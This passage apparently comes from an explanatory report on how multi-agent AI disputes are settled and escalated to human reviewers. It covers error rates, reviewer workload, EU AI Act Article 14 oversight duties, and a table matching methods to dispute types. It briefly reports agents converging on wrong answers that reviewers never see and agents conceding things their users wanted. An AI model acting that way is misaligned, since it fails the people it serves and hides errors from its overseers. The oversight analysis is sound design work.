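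The company could have the agents try to settle their disputes before a person reviews them. If structured resolution gave the results that Jiang and colleagues reported, about 20 of the 1,000 disputes would still be open, and one person could decide them in under four hours. But in more than 350 of the others, the agents would have agreed on a wrong answer, and no reviewer would see the mistake. The company could reduce this risk by also having someone check a random sample of settled disputes. Checking 50 a day would take a little over eight hours, and would show within a few days whether the error rate was closer to 5% or 35%.

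Ten minutes may also be too short. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that escalation doesn't work if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide. A reviewer who has to clear 48 disputes a day has a strong incentive to accept whichever recommendation is stated more confidently. The company would then have a person approving every decision without exercising much judgment.

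Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to review each decision, and it doesn't limit how many disputes one person may handle. The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

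### Matching the method to the dispute

A person who takes on a dispute still has to work out what kind it is. The table combines the test results above with Mirsky and colleagues' distinction among disputes that call for inquiry, deliberation or negotiation.

| Disagreement about | Methods that suit it | Main way they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Find the crux and check it; vote if errors are mostly independent; send cases to a person when two systems differ | Agents share a mistake and agree on it |
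| Plans | Set out the arguments and compare the plans against a common aim; accept partial agreement if any common plan will do | The list of arguments leaves out a decisive objection, or the parties don't share the aim |
| Interests | Negotiate, or have someone with authority over both parties allocate what they are competing for | The stronger negotiator wins, or agents give up something their users wanted |
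| Values | Show how each party ranks the values, then ask the person entitled to decide | A vote or forced consensus hides whose priorities prevailed |
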